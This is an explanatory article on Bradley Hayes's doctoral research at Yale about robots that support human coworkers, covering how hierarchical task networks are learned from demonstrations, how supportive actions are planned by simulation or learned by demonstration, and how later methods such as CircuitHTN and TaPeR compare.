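# Bradley Hayes's doctoral work at Yale on robots that support human coworkers

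## Collaboration as a problem of modelling the human's task

Human-robot collaboration is the branch of robotics concerned with people and robots that share a workspace and a job. Bradley Hayes worked in this field as a doctoral student in computer scientist Brian Scassellati's Social Robotics Lab at Yale University. He studied how a robot can make a person's part of a job easier. In one of his examples, a person building a chair attaches the left support while the robot holds the material steady.

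*Social Hierarchical Learning* (Hayes, 2015), a short account of Hayes's dissertation research for a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), describes a leader-assistant paradigm, in which the person does the main task and the robot helps. Assembling a chair, for example, is a sequential manipulation task, a job that involves handling objects in several steps, some of which must come before others. A robot that holds a support still during assembly is performing what Hayes calls a "supportive behavior".

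Hayes received his doctorate in 2015. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Bradley Hayes* entry lists his dissertation as *Supportive Behaviors for Human-Robot Teaming* and his adviser as Scassellati. Scassellati joined the Yale faculty in 2001, according to the Yale Science and Engineering Association's *2019 Meritorious Service Award* notice, and much of his research concerns computational models of how infants acquire social skills. Hayes is now an associate professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, and before that he spent eight years at the Yale lab and in the Interactive Robotics Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to CU Boulder's *Bradley Hayes* page.

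### Why a helper

Factory robots already do whole jobs alone, but they repeat the same few motions on an assembly line, and a small workshop or a home needs a machine that can do many different things. Weir (2015) reported from the Yale lab in *Can robots make good teammates?* that a supportive robot has to learn about the task and its teammate's preferences, but does not need the mechanical skill to do the entire task. To attach the chair's support alone, a robot would have to align two parts, start a screw and drive it with the right force. To help a person do it, the robot needs to grip firmly, and to hold and let go at the right times.

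Hayes told Weir that helpful robots could change people's lives without anyone "waiting 20 years for us to solve some of the difficult problems" of robots that do everything themselves. He saw uses in small-scale, flexible manufacturing, and in the homes of people who have lost some of their independence and could use help with the dishes. He said it was "only now" becoming feasible to build robots that could safely work near people.

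Robots that could do a whole job by themselves existed by then. In August 2013 Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory, showed two robots assembling a piece of IKEA furniture without human help. Tobe (2013) reported in *CSAIL demos two robots assembling IKEA furniture* that the robots worked from the product's design file and a library of the necessary actions. So robots could build furniture, but Hayes's argument was about variety, and these robots depended on somebody having prepared the file and the actions beforehand.

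Other researchers had also built a robot helper, described in Popular Science's *A Robot Helps To Put Together An IKEA Table* (2013), which learned when to stiffen its arm so that a person could attach a table leg. The magazine's writer would have preferred a robot that did "all the dirty work". The complaint is fair, because a helper saves effort but the person still has to be there for the whole job.

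Hayes still held his view when Nash (2019) interviewed him for *Using Natural Language in Human-Robot Collaboration with Brad Hayes* about why collaboration may at times be preferable to full autonomy. The twenty years have not yet passed, and robots still cannot do some chores reliably. An October 2026 article on Robohub, which also hosts Nash's interview, reported that no robot system could reliably handle the whole laundry process.

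### The working vocabulary

Hayes's programme uses tools from robot learning and probability theory. In learning from demonstration, a person teaches the robot by showing it the task. The teacher builds the chair once or a few times, and software infers what to remember and how to generalise, according to *Collaborative Robot Learning From Demonstration Using Hierarchical Task Networks*, which describes a project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. A motor primitive is a basic movement skill, such as grasping the support or holding it still, that forms part of longer behaviour. A subgoal is the intermediate result of a step, such as having the left support in place.

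A hierarchical task network (HTN) is a tree that breaks a job into subtasks and basic actions and records their permitted order. For example, "build the chair" might be at the top, with "build the frame" and "fit the seat" below it. "Build the frame" might then divide into attaching each of two supports, which the builder can do in either order as long as both are on before the seat.

A Markov decision process models a series of choices. It consists of a set of states (which parts are on the chair), a set of actions (attach the left support), a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each outcome. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the chair reached it. In the semi-Markov form, actions take varying amounts of time, so the probability also covers the duration τ and is written P(s′, τ | s, a). This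 suits furniture assembly, where one support may take ten seconds to attach and the next a minute.

In a hidden Markov model, the state changes from step to step, but an observer sees only imperfect signs of it. When the robot's camera picks up a hand moving toward a part, for example, the robot has to estimate which subgoal the person is pursuing. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds the robot's actions and their rewards to this model. If the robot cannot tell whether the screw is tight, it must weigh the minor harm of holding the support too long against the greater harm of letting it fall.

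### Three parts, in different states of completion

Hayes divided the research into learning task structure, planning for the team, and learning supportive actions. Hayes argued that engineers already had efficient tools for estimating the state of a job, inferring a person's goal and planning actions, but that many of these tools need a rich hierarchical model of the task beforehand, so learning task structure comes first. Extracting such a model from demonstrations is often intractable with the sensor data a robot has.

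*Discovering task constraints through observation and active learning* (Hayes and Scassellati, 2014) had already presented and tested a method by which the robot asks its teachers for more informative demonstrations. An algorithm that constructs HTNs from the order in which subgoals must come was under review. It very probably became *Autonomously constructing hierarchical task networks for planning and human-robot collaboration* (Hayes and Scassellati, 2016), which appeared at a robotics conference in Stockholm in May 2016. Hayes had also built a proof of concept of a hierarchical hidden Markov model taken directly from the finished tree. This model lets the robot be confident that the person is building the frame while it is still unsure which support comes next.

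The planner, which was still in progress in 2015, takes the tree as input. Hayes followed earlier work by Tomás Lozano-Pérez and Leslie Kaelbling in linking the symbolic problem of which step to do next with the geometric problem of whether the arm can reach and the parts will fit. He wanted to extend the method to surroundings that change during the work, and to arrange the constraints in a hierarchy so that the planner would more often find a workable plan in live use. He also wanted human social signals to influence which goals come first and who does which subtask. He wrote that people use many non-verbal signals to convey intent, needs and preferences, and that robots typically ignore them. He planned to add spoken language understanding later, using the learned tree and the current situation to interpret the words.

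The last part, supportive actions, draws on the other two. The robot gets an action from a planner or a person's demonstration and stores it with the subgoal it serves. For example, it stores "hold the material" with "attach left support". Hayes distinguished five kinds of support. He had presented some of this work at a 2014 workshop, but he wrote that the research "seeks to develop" the algorithms for learning and using such actions during a live task.

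The social-signal planner probably never appeared as a paper of its own, though parts of it may be in the dissertation. The online bibliography *Bradley Hayes* lists at least 63 papers from 2013 to 2025, and no title matches the planner as Hayes described it. The closest paper is *Effective robot teammate behaviors for supporting sequential manipulation tasks* (2015). It combines symbolic and geometric planning, and Hayes and Scassellati tested it on circuit-building problems, but its abstract doesn't mention social signals. Two other titles are related. One, from 2013, is about detecting "social force" to improve implicit communication, but it predates the planner. The other, from 2016, is about the robot's own nonverbal behaviour. The language work did continue, with a 2023 title in the same list about a natural language interface for assigning tasks among several agents.

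### The premise

The three parts share one idea, which Hayes stated for planning. Given a hierarchical task model, planning a complex job for several agents becomes "a problem of role assignment". As an invented example, if a person and a robot can each make ten different movements at any moment, they have a hundred joint choices per moment and 10⁴⁰ possible sequences over twenty moments. A task tree with six subtasks that either of them could do leaves 2⁶, or 64, ways to divide the work. Someone still has to check the order and the geometry, but the search is far smaller. In the leader-assistant arrangement the roles are narrower still, because the person keeps the main subtasks and the robot only chooses which support to give.

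The same model simplifies the job of following the person. The robot does not try to read the person's mind in general. It estimates which subgoal the person is on, and each subgoal is a state in a hidden Markov model. After every observation the robot updates its belief in each subgoal g:

new belief in g ∝ P(observation | g) × Σ P(g | g′) × old belief in g′

The sum runs over the subgoals g′ that the person may have been on a moment ago, and ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to one. Each subgoal has a POMDP that encodes the supportive action, so the robot uses the hidden Markov model to determine which step needs help and the POMDP to determine how to give it.

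Suppose either of the chair's supports can be attached next, and people reach left 80% of the time when they are about to attach the left support and 20% of the time when they are about to attach the right one. If both supports were equally likely beforehand, the robot should put the probability of the left support at 80% after seeing the person reach left. If earlier demonstrations had shown the left support coming first 95% of the time, that probability should be about 99%. Knowing the task helps the robot in this case, but if a person who likes to start on the right reaches right, the same robot will still put the probability of the left support at about 83% and may well steady the wrong part.

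The premise is strongest where the task dictates what people do, and weaker where they have a choice. An HTN records the orders in which steps may be done, but not which order a particular person prefers, which Hayes himself says a helper also needs to know. The planner in the 2015 programme was to get some of this information from social signals, so its apparent absence from the published work matters. The Yale lab returned to personalisation in *How to be Helpful?* (2017).

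### Shared mental models and Chaski

Researchers who study military, aviation and medical teams have an older idea of teamwork, in which teammates can anticipate one another because they have shared mental models, a common understanding of who is responsible for what and who needs which information. Hayes cites earlier work by Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah, who in 2013 tried to build such models in human-robot teams through cross-training. The person and the robot swap roles, so the person learns about the robot as well. Under Hayes's premise, only the robot needs an explicit model. This requires less of the person but leaves open whether the person can predict what the robot will do.

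Chaski, an earlier system from MIT, used a plan instead of the shared mental model. In *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System* (2011), Shah, Wiken and colleagues gave Chaski a list of activities, their order, the deadlines, and which team member could do each activity and how fast. Chaski compiles all the possible divisions of labour into a compact form in advance, so the robot can choose its next activity quickly during the job. The robot favours choices that keep the person from waiting.

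Sixteen people each built three block structures with a mobile robot called Nexi. Only the person could assemble the blocks, but either could fetch bags of them. Eight participants worked with Chaski and eight ordered each delivery aloud. Those who gave orders spent an average of 44 seconds watching the robot with no blocks in hand, compared with 6 seconds for the Chaski group, a reduction reported as 85%. The ordering group took nearly 14 minutes on average, so the 38 seconds saved were less than 5% of the job, and the difference in completion time was not statistically significant. The Chaski group agreed significantly more strongly with only one of seventeen questionnaire statements, that the robot was trustworthy, and with that many comparisons one such result could easily be chance.

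The experiment also did not directly test the leader-assistant arrangement, although Shah and colleagues designed Chaski for it too. They tested Chaski under what they call Equal Partners, in which each member has the authority to choose its own actions and their timing. The bigger difference from Hayes's programme is that the researchers wrote the robot's plan and the participants announced the start and finish of every activity in scripted phrases, while Chaski did not interpret anyone's intent. Hayes wanted the robot to learn the plan from demonstrations and work out the person's progress by watching. Both steps can introduce mistakes that Chaski's users did not face.

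## How the robot learns the structure of a task

The method that Hayes and Scassellati published in 2016 turns demonstrations into a graph and then folds the graph into a tree, the HTN.

### From demonstrations to a tree

As an illustration, take a chair that goes together in four steps. The builder fits the left leg (L) and the right leg (R) in either order, then the seat (S), then the back (B). One person demonstrates L-R-S-B and another demonstrates R-L-S-B. The robot first records the states that the chair passed through and the step that followed each one:

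| Parts fitted so far | Next step in the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| none | L or R |
| L | R |
| R | L |
| L, R | S |
| L, R, S | B |
| L, R, S, B | none, the chair is finished |

In this first graph, the six states are the points and the actions are the arrows between them. The robot then converts it into a conjugate task graph, in which each action is a point and an arrow from one action to another means that somebody did the second immediately after the first. The chair's graph now has four points and five arrows: L→R, R→L, L→S, R→S and S→B. Hayes and Scassellati had used this kind of graph in 2014, which they called an action-space graph.

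Next the robot looks for groups to merge. L and R have arrows to each other and the same neighbours outside the pair, since either can begin the job and either can lead to S. They form a clique, so the robot replaces them with a single point, {L, R}. That leaves a chain of three points in a row, {L, R}→S→B, which the robot also merges. Only one point remains, so the merging stops. In a bigger job, merging a clique often produces a new chain and vice versa, so the robot repeats both operations until neither applies.

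The record of these merges, read from last to first, is the HTN. "Build the chair" is at the top, and its three parts are "fit the legs," "fit the seat" and "fit the back," which must be done in that order. L and R are under "fit the legs" and can be done in either order.

The swap keeps the graph small. Four legs that can be attached in any order produce 16 states but only four actions, and eight legs produce 256 states but only eight actions. *Neural Task Graphs* (Huang, Nair and colleagues, 2018) adopted the conjugate task graph for this reason. Its system learned from video, in which almost every image is a new state but the list of possible actions is usually short.

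The smaller graph also holds less information. The arrow L→S is correct only if the right leg is already on, and the four points don't record whether it is, so the robot has to keep that condition somewhere else. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among the arrows leading out of an action based on the current image. In one block-stacking run, the system reached the action "move B" twice and correctly followed a different arrow the second time.

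Hayes valued the method because it requires little prior knowledge. Nobody has to write a logical rule such as "the seat requires two legs". The method does need some way to recognise each step in the recording, because otherwise the robot has no steps, such as L and R, to put in order.

### Asking for a better demonstration

Two demonstrations were enough for this chair because two legs have only two possible orders. With four legs, a full clique has twelve arrows, one in each direction for every pair, and a single demonstration shows only three of them. Four demonstrations can cover all twelve with the right orders, such as 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2. If builders choose at random, each arrow has a one in four chance of appearing in any demonstration, so after ten demonstrations the robot would still be missing an average of 12 × (3/4)¹⁰, or about 0.7, arrows. Real people are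 worse than random because somebody who always starts at the front left will never show the robot that other starts are allowed.

Hayes and Scassellati addressed this problem in 2014 with active learning, in which the robot asks for the demonstrations it would learn the most from. They argued that a robot's teachers may have little time or patience, and may not know the structure of the task themselves. For the four-legged chair, the robot could usefully ask for a demonstration that starts with a leg nobody has started with yet.

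Hayes and Scassellati developed two strategies for choosing such requests, both based on the action-space graph. They tested the strategies in a pilot study on three classes of task structure. Then they modeled the pilot's participants to create simulated instructors, which taught the robot 12 more complex food preparation tasks. Active learning worked better when the requests drew on features, presumably properties of the steps such as the objects they involve. The advantage was greatest with several instructors, and the results were similar for the food preparation tasks.

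The paper's abstract does not give the size of the improvement. The second test shows that the strategies carry over to longer and more realistic tasks. Because its simulated instructors behaved like the people in the pilot, the test does not show that the strategies would work with people whose habits are different.

### Following a person through the tree

Once the robot has a tree, it can estimate what a person is doing at several levels of detail. Suppose that someone building the illustrative chair reaches toward the box of parts, and the robot puts the probability of the left leg at 48%, the right leg at 47% and the seat at 5%. With a flat list of steps the robot has no good guess. With the tree it can add up the steps in each group:

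belief in a group = sum of the beliefs in the steps under it

The probability that the person is fitting a leg is therefore 95%. That is high enough for the robot to fetch a screwdriver, which is needed for either leg, but it doesn't tell the robot which leg to hold.

The hierarchy for a real chair has more levels. Hayes drew one for an IKEA chair in a later set of slides, *Explainable AI for Human-Robot Collaboration*. The main steps are to orient the rear frame, attach the supports, attach the front frame and add the seat. Attaching the supports divides into left and right, and each side divides into small actions such as getting a peg, placing a bolt and screwing it in.

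Hayes's proof of concept used a hierarchical hidden Markov model to make such estimates. Each state at an upper level of the model contains a smaller model of the steps below it. Hayes reported that this approach improved the robot's estimate of the current state and kept the computational savings of a hierarchy, but gave no accuracy figures and did not name the tasks. Hayes also expected robots to reuse the upper levels in new tasks. For example, a robot that had learned to attach a support with a peg and a bolt might recognise the same group of steps in the assembly of a different chair.

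### A test by another group

In 2020, Chen, Shrivatsav and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology compared the method, which they called CC-HTN (clique/chain HTN), with two others in *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks with Preferences from Unannotated Demonstrations*. The first, pHTN, learns a probabilistic grammar of action sequences. The second, their own CircuitHTN, simplifies a graph of demonstrations as an electrical engineer simplifies a network of resistors. It merges steps in series into a sequence and steps in parallel into a choice, and it stores how often the demonstrators took each option.

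They began with a small case. A robot sees three demonstrations of serving two drinks, and each glass must get its ice before its drink:

1. ice 1, drink 1, ice 2, drink 2, serve
2. ice 1, ice 2, drink 1, drink 2, serve
3. ice 1, ice 2, drink 2, drink 1, serve

CC-HTN produced a compact tree that could not reproduce the first demonstration, in which the person finishes one glass before starting the other. A tree that puts ice in both glasses and then pours the drinks in either order would have this limitation. More examples would not fix this. If the robot must finish each merged group before it starts the next, and each action appears only once in the tree, no arrangement of cliques and chains can produce all three demonstrations without also allowing a drink to go in before its ice. CircuitHTN reproduced all three because each point in its model combines an action with the state in which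 it happened, so the same action can appear in several places.

For a larger test, ten university students, six of them with no background in robotics, each controlled a simulated robot arm to set a table. Plates had to go down before food, but silverware could go down at any time. Chen and colleagues drew 80 different sets of two, four, six or eight demonstrations from the ten and ran each method on them. As the sets grew, CC-HTN failed more often to produce a tree, because clean cliques and chains became harder to find. This is a problem for a method that learns from demonstrations, since a teacher who shows the robot another valid order may leave it with no model at all.

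The second task was making a salad, using recordings from 50Salads, an existing dataset unrelated to the rival methods. People made different salads and sometimes left a step half done and came back to it. Every method failed more often as the number of demonstrations rose to ten, but pHTN and the full version of CircuitHTN still built trees for 85% of the large sets.

Every plan drawn from the trees that CC-HTN did build ended in a valid salad, with chopped lettuce, tomato, cheese and a complete dressing, while 8% to 12% of pHTN's plans did not. CC-HTN's plans were also shorter than the demonstrations, which would suit a robot making the salad alone.

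Chen and colleagues drew 100 plans from the graph of demonstrations and 100 from each learned tree, then compared how often each step came before every other step. The plans from CircuitHTN and pHTN came close to the demonstrators' habits in both tasks, but CC-HTN's did not. A clique records that the legs can go on in either order, but not how often people start with the left one, so a helper would have to learn that separately.

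### Does the conjugate graph discard too much?

Cheng, Sun and Tomizuka (2021), in *Human-Aware Robot Task Planning Based on a Hierarchical Task Model*, objected that the conjugate task graph "shrinks the task space" and so suits fewer uses. They didn't explain further, but they probably meant that it merges different situations. In the drinks example, "ice in glass 2" is a single point in the conjugate graph, whether glass 1 is full or still has no drink in it. Keeping the states avoids this but makes the graph larger. In Chen and colleagues' table-setting task, eight demonstrations produced a graph with an average of 96 points and 104 arrows.

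Cheng and colleagues kept the idea of merging but applied it directly to the demonstrated sequences instead of a graph. Their algorithm looks for a run of steps that every demonstration shares and merges it as a sequence. It then looks for a run that appears forwards in one demonstration and backwards in another, and merges it as a group with no fixed order. In the chair example, S-B appears in both demonstrations, so it is a sequence. L-R appears in one and R-L in the other, so the legs are independent. With four legs, the conjugate graph would need at least four demonstrations. This algorithm would need only two, 1-2-3-4 and 4-3-2-1, because together they show every pair of legs in both orders.

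The saving depends on the assumption that people do not interrupt one sequence to do part of another. Cheng and colleagues considered this a weak assumption that reasonable people satisfy. It may hold when someone picks up a computer fan and inserts it, but the second and third drinks demonstrations violate it, even though putting ice in both glasses first is reasonable.

### Fewer labels and messier demonstrations

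All of these methods start from a list of named steps, and much of the later work involves doing without that list or coping with errors in it. Software can already produce such a list from video in some settings. A 2025 review, *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, covers a planning method that builds a hierarchical model from videos of an operator at work.

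Huang and colleagues built a system that learns a new task from a single video. One neural network turns the video into a list of actions, and another adds arrows between actions to mark possible orders that the video did not show. The second network learns which kinds of steps tend to be interchangeable by training on many related tasks, each with several demonstrations. In block stacking, the system's success rate was over 25% higher than that of an earlier method that needed hierarchical labels. The system still needed a list of actions for every training video, and every action in the new task had to have appeared in training. Those requirements are reasonable for stacking blocks but harder to meet in a workshop that takes on new products.

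Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) class Hayes and Scassellati's method as weakly supervised because it needs some labels. Their own system, described in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, needs none. It cuts recordings of two video games, Craftax and Minecraft, into stretches that look alike, and is given only the maximum number of skills to look for. It then compresses the resulting sequence of skills by replacing each repeated pair of neighbours with a new symbol, and the nested symbols form the hierarchy. The system produced better hierarchies than two earlier methods that received more information.

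However, given L-R-S-B and R-L-S-B, the compression would make the repeated S-B a unit and treat L-R and R-L as unrelated. It would miss that L and R can be done in either order, which is the only flexibility in the task that a robot coworker could use. The system also had 500 recordings for each task, far more than anyone will make of a chair being assembled.

Work on physical manipulation has instead moved towards using very few demonstrations. *SparTa* (Röfer, Heppert and Valada, 2026) extracts steps from the movements of objects. A step occurs when an object changes what it is connected to, as when a hand picks up a cup or puts it on a tray. *TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026) uses these steps to work out which ones must come before others. It points out that clique and chain methods derive a task's structure from a graph that is already largely clean. A few real demonstrations,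 with steps in different orders and some of them misidentified, do not produce such a graph.

TaPeR therefore starts with probabilities. If step i came before step j in k out of n demonstrations, the evidence from order alone is

T = 1 − I(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function evaluated at one half. When all n demonstrations agree, this comes to 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹. In the chair example the left leg preceded the seat in both demonstrations, so T is 87.5%, and seven demonstrations that agreed would raise it to 99.6%. The left leg preceded the right leg in one of the two, so T is 50% in each direction, and the next stage of the calculation reduces both arrows to zero.

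TaPeR also uses what happens to the objects. If one step picks up an object and another puts it down, the pickup probably has to come first. If cutlery always ends up in the same position relative to a plate, the plate probably has to go down first. This information helps most when the demonstrators all work in the same order by habit, because their demonstrations alone would make that order look compulsory.

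Röfer and colleagues tested the method on eight new tasks of up to 14 steps, such as making three coffees and delivering them on a tray. They scored each graph with F1, which penalizes both missing and extra arrows and is 1 for a perfect result. When they chose demonstrations with similar orders, TaPeR scored 0.92, and an older rule, which treats an order as compulsory until a demonstration breaks it, scored 0.82. When the demonstrations varied freely, TaPeR scored higher with two or three of them, but the older rule scored higher with more. A real robot carried out three of the tasks in orders sampled from the learned graphs, although its movements were sensitive to where the objects stood.

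TaPeR produces a flat graph of which steps must come before others, so a robot would still have to build a tree from it to follow a person at several levels of detail. But TaPeR deals with two of CC-HTN's weaknesses, the need for many demonstrations and the need for clean ones.

Examples can also come from language models. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, had a language model solve small planning problems, such as sending a package by truck and aeroplane. A program checked each solution step by step, and the system learned HTN methods from the correct ones, beginning with the simplest subtasks. It then applied these methods to larger problems. Without this preparation, the same planner failed on medium and large problems in two of the four domains.

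This approach requires no human demonstrations, but someone must first write down what every action requires and changes. Hayes wanted to spare people that work, which is much easier for packages than for a chair leg that has to line up with a hole. Examples from a language model also contain nothing about how a particular coworker likes to build the chair.

The robot still needs to learn that by watching people or asking them. Röfer and colleagues suggest that a future version of TaPeR could ask a human operator about the parts of its graph that seem unlikely given the demonstrations. Hayes and Scassellati had their robot do something similar in 2014.

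## How the robot chooses and learns supportive actions

A robot that knows a person is attaching the left support still has to work out how to help. Hayes described how the robot can search for a helpful action by simulating the task, or learn one from a person's demonstration. Either way, the action is meant to reduce the thinking or dexterity that the coworker's current step requires.

### Five kinds of support

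Hayes sorted supportive actions into five categories and wrote that each needs a different basis of approach, but did not spell out what the robot would have to know. In the chair task, the categories and their likely demands might look like this:

| Kind of support | Example | What the robot would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising materials | Holding the left support still while the person drives a screw | Which part to hold, where to grip it, when to let go |
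| Fetching materials | Bringing the screwdriver | Which tools and parts the step uses, where they are, what the person can reach |
| Handling an object together | Lifting one end of a heavy seat | Where the person is taking the seat, and how fast |
| Improving awareness | Lighting up a bolt hole under the frame | What the person needs to see and has not noticed |
| Guiding progress through the task | Reminding the person to fit both supports before the seat | Which steps are finished and which must come next |

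Fetching requires the least knowledge of the person. *How to be Helpful?* points out that the robot does not have to see how far a screw has gone in, as long as it knows which objects the step uses. Lifting a seat together is harder because both partners push on the same object at once, so a robot that guesses the direction wrong immediately pushes against the person.

A task model is least useful for improving awareness. It can specify which hole a bolt goes into, but not whether the builder has already found it. The robot can base guidance directly on the learned hierarchy, but a builder who has made fifty chairs will not want reminders.

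Some help does not fit neatly into any of the five categories. Weir listed organising a workspace among the skills the Yale robots were learning, and taking away an empty tray involves neither fetching nor steadying. A robot that searches through possible changes to the workspace could find this kind of help without a category for it.

### Finding help by simulation

The planner that Hayes and Scassellati published in 2015 conducts such a search. Their abstract describes it as an "agent-decoupled" approach to task and motion planning, which produces actions that reduce a teammate's cognitive and kinematic burdens. The kinematic burden is the work of reaching and moving. In later slides, Hayes set out what appears to be the same planner in four steps:

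1. The robot proposes alternative versions of the workspace, each of which changes one thing.
2. It simulates the person's work in each version, from the person's perspective, to see whether the task becomes easier.
3. It simulates its own actions to estimate the cost of creating that version.
4. It chooses the version with the largest benefit minus cost, and carries out the plan that creates it.

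In an example with invented numbers, a step takes the person 60 seconds. If the robot fetches the screwdriver, the step takes 48 seconds, a benefit of 12. If the robot puts a tray in the way, the step takes 66 seconds, a benefit of −6. Bringing the whole toolbox would cut the step to 45 seconds, a benefit of 15, but the toolbox is heavy. If the robot subtracts its own effort, counted as 9 seconds for the toolbox and 3 for the screwdriver, the toolbox scores 6 and the screwdriver scores 9. The robot therefore fetches the screwdriver, even though the toolbox would save the person more time.

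"Agent-decoupled" most likely refers to the separation between the second and third steps. The robot simulates the person's work and its own work separately, instead of making one joint plan for both. This suits a human leader, who has not agreed to follow a robot's plan. It also reduces the number of sequences to search. In the earlier example with ten moves per agent, the number falls from 10⁴⁰ joint sequences to 2 × 10²⁰ sequences across two separate searches. That is still far too many to try one by one, and the robot has to repeat the work for every version of the workspace.

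The separation cannot be complete because the two agents share a table. Hayes noted that the cost estimate must include conflicts over resources, such as when the robot is holding the screwdriver and the person wants it. It must also account for the space the robot has to leave for the person's arms.

The planner needs symbolic reasoning to determine that attaching the support comes next and requires a screwdriver. It needs geometric reasoning to determine whether the person can reach that screwdriver and whether a tray blocks the way. A screwdriver beside the person's hand and one behind the chair could both count as "on the table" in a purely symbolic description. A robot that used only geometry might move hard-to-reach glue closer to the person, even though building this chair doesn't require glue.

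### Which way will the person do it?

A change that helps with one way of doing a step may hinder another. In Hayes's slides, the robot therefore chooses the support policy ξ, from a set Ξ, that minimises the expected cost of the leader's policy π, from a set Π, for solving the task T from the current state s_c. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The expected cost depends on how much weight the robot gives each policy in Π, and Hayes remarked that the choice of weights "makes a big difference".

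Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the person knows a quick way to do a step, which takes 60 seconds, and a slow way, which takes 90. By moving a box of parts, the robot would cut the quick way to 48 seconds but lengthen the slow way to 110. Hayes described four ways to weight the two plans:

- **Uniform** weighting treats all known plans as equally likely and important. The changes of −12 and +20 seconds average out to a loss of 4 seconds, so the robot leaves the box alone.
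- **Greedy** weighting considers only the best-known plan. The robot sees a gain of 12 seconds and moves the box.
- **Optimality-proportional** weighting gives a plan less weight the longer it takes compared with the best one. The robot moves the box if the slow plan counts for less than 60% as much as the quick one.
- **Error mitigation** gives negative weight to plans that are worse than some cutoff. The 20 seconds added to the slow plan now count in favour of moving the box.

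In error mitigation, the robot deliberately makes a poor plan harder to follow. Hayes scaled down the negative weights on poor plans because a good plan may share some of their steps. This approach makes sense if the slow plan is a mistake, but the robot will also obstruct someone who works slowly because of a sore shoulder.

The four weightings either ignore the differences between plans or rank plans by how long they take. None uses a record of how often people choose each plan, which the robot would need to predict a particular coworker. The tree of cliques and chains would not supply that record either, but the frequencies CircuitHTN stores would be a natural source of weights.

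### The circuit-building test

Hayes and Scassellati evaluated the planner on circuit-building problems, which they describe as complex in their abstract. They name no rival method and give no figures there, so the abstract does not establish how much the planner helped. Circuit building was a reasonable choice of task because a planner has to deal with both the order of the steps and the geometry of the workspace. Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, group it with Lego assembly and food preparation as jobs that have partly ordered steps and a shared space.

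Baraglia and colleagues describe the planner as reducing cognitive and physical load on the human, which was its purpose, but the results came from simulation. A lower cost for a simulated leader is stronger evidence that the search works as designed than that a real person would find the job less tiring or confusing.

In the 2017 preprint of *How to be Helpful?*, Olivier Mangin, Alessandro Roncone and Scassellati wrote that the planner was the only work they knew of that directly tackled how to support a human partner, but that its simulation results fell short of a practical demonstration. They kept this criticism in the 2022 journal version, though by then they counted a few such works. Scassellati had also co-written the planner paper, so he was partly criticizing his own work. The three went on to build a physical system.

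The objection matters more for this planner than for many others because the robot must know in advance the set of policies that the person might follow, another limitation that Hayes acknowledged. In a simulation, a researcher can take the leader's behaviour from that set, but a real builder may put the screws in loosely, fit the seat to check the alignment and then go back to tighten everything. If that plan isn't in the robot's set, the robot will score its help against a plan that the person isn't following.

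One of two further limits Hayes listed in the slides is that the planner looks less than ten seconds ahead. It might predict that the person is about to need the screwdriver, but it could not predict that a tray will be in the way forty seconds later.

The other limit is choosing which workspaces to simulate, which Hayes called "incredibly difficult". With 20 objects and 100 places to put each one, there are 2,000 single changes to consider. If the person has 50 possible plans, the robot needs 100,000 simulations to check every change against every plan. That is consistent with Hayes's remark to Weir that the robot tries "hundreds of thousands" of possibilities. Considering one change at a time limits the number of simulations, but the robot can miss help that takes two changes, such as clearing a space and then putting a part there, if neither change is useful alone.

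### Learning help from a demonstration

The other method is to show the robot what to do. Hayes and Scassellati presented it in *Online Development of Assistive Robot Behaviors for Collaborative Manipulation and Human-Robot Teamwork*, a paper at AAAI's 2014 *Machine Learning for Interactive Systems* workshop. For example, someone can show the robot how to hold the left support during chair assembly. The robot can then offer the same help when it next estimates that a person has reached that subgoal.

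In the 2015 summary, Hayes described what the robot learns as a complement to the person's skill. A semi-Markov decision process can treat a skill that takes several movements, such as attaching a support, as a single "option". The robot learns a second set of movements to go with the option, without having to learn the option itself. Hayes thought this would be most useful for jobs that the robot could not do by itself, or that would be unsafe or inefficient for one person.

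The robot also has to decide how sure it must be before it helps. Suppose that holding the left support saves 12 seconds if the person is attaching it and wastes 6 seconds if not. If p is the probability that the person is on that step, holding pays on average when

12p > 6(1 − p)

which means that p must be above one third. If a wrong guess could knock the frame over and cost 60 seconds, p would have to be above 83%. These numbers are invented, and a full POMDP would also consider waiting for a better view. They show why a robot might fetch a screwdriver on a hunch but should not take hold of a part on one.

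In the slides, Hayes noted that the robot can also pass a demonstrated support policy to higher-level nodes in the task tree. For instance, if the robot has learned to steady both the left and the right support, it could link steadying to the parent task, "attach supports". It should not link steadying to the whole chair, because the seat may need lifting instead.

Hayes gave no success rates for this method in the 2015 summary and listed several weaknesses in the later slides. The robot learns only before deployment. Its behaviour is fixed during the job, so it can react but cannot invent a better way to help when the table is arranged differently. Hayes also asked what happens if "you're not the one programming the support policy". For example, if a right-handed teacher shows the robot where to place the screwdriver, a left-handed coworker may have to reach across the chair for it.

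More generally, Hayes argued in the slides that expert demonstrations work well when the robot will later do the same job alone, but may work less well for teaching a helper, whose best action depends on what its teammate does. A deliberately imperfect demonstration may sometimes teach more. For example, a teacher could hold the support loosely, let it slip, and then hold it properly. This would give the robot evidence that the purpose is to keep the part still, not merely to put its gripper in a certain place.

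### Choosing between the two

In the interview with Weir, Hayes said that simulation can take a long time and that, for certain tasks, the robot may never work out how to help. A demonstration gives the robot a usable example straight away, he said, but the robot must then "figure out if it's a good idea to generalize that skill" to new situations.

In the slides, Hayes clearly hoped for more from simulation than from demonstration. A robot that works out how to help can discover kinds of help that nobody has shown it, and Hayes expected this to lead to a deeper understanding of the task. Demonstration needs a human expert and does not scale to many tasks. If a chair has eight subgoals and each needs two demonstrations, the teacher gives 16. A workshop with 30 such products would need 480, unless the robot could reuse some of them. But for a workshop that makes only one kind of chair, giving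 16 demonstrations may be much easier than building a simulator and listing the ways people might work.

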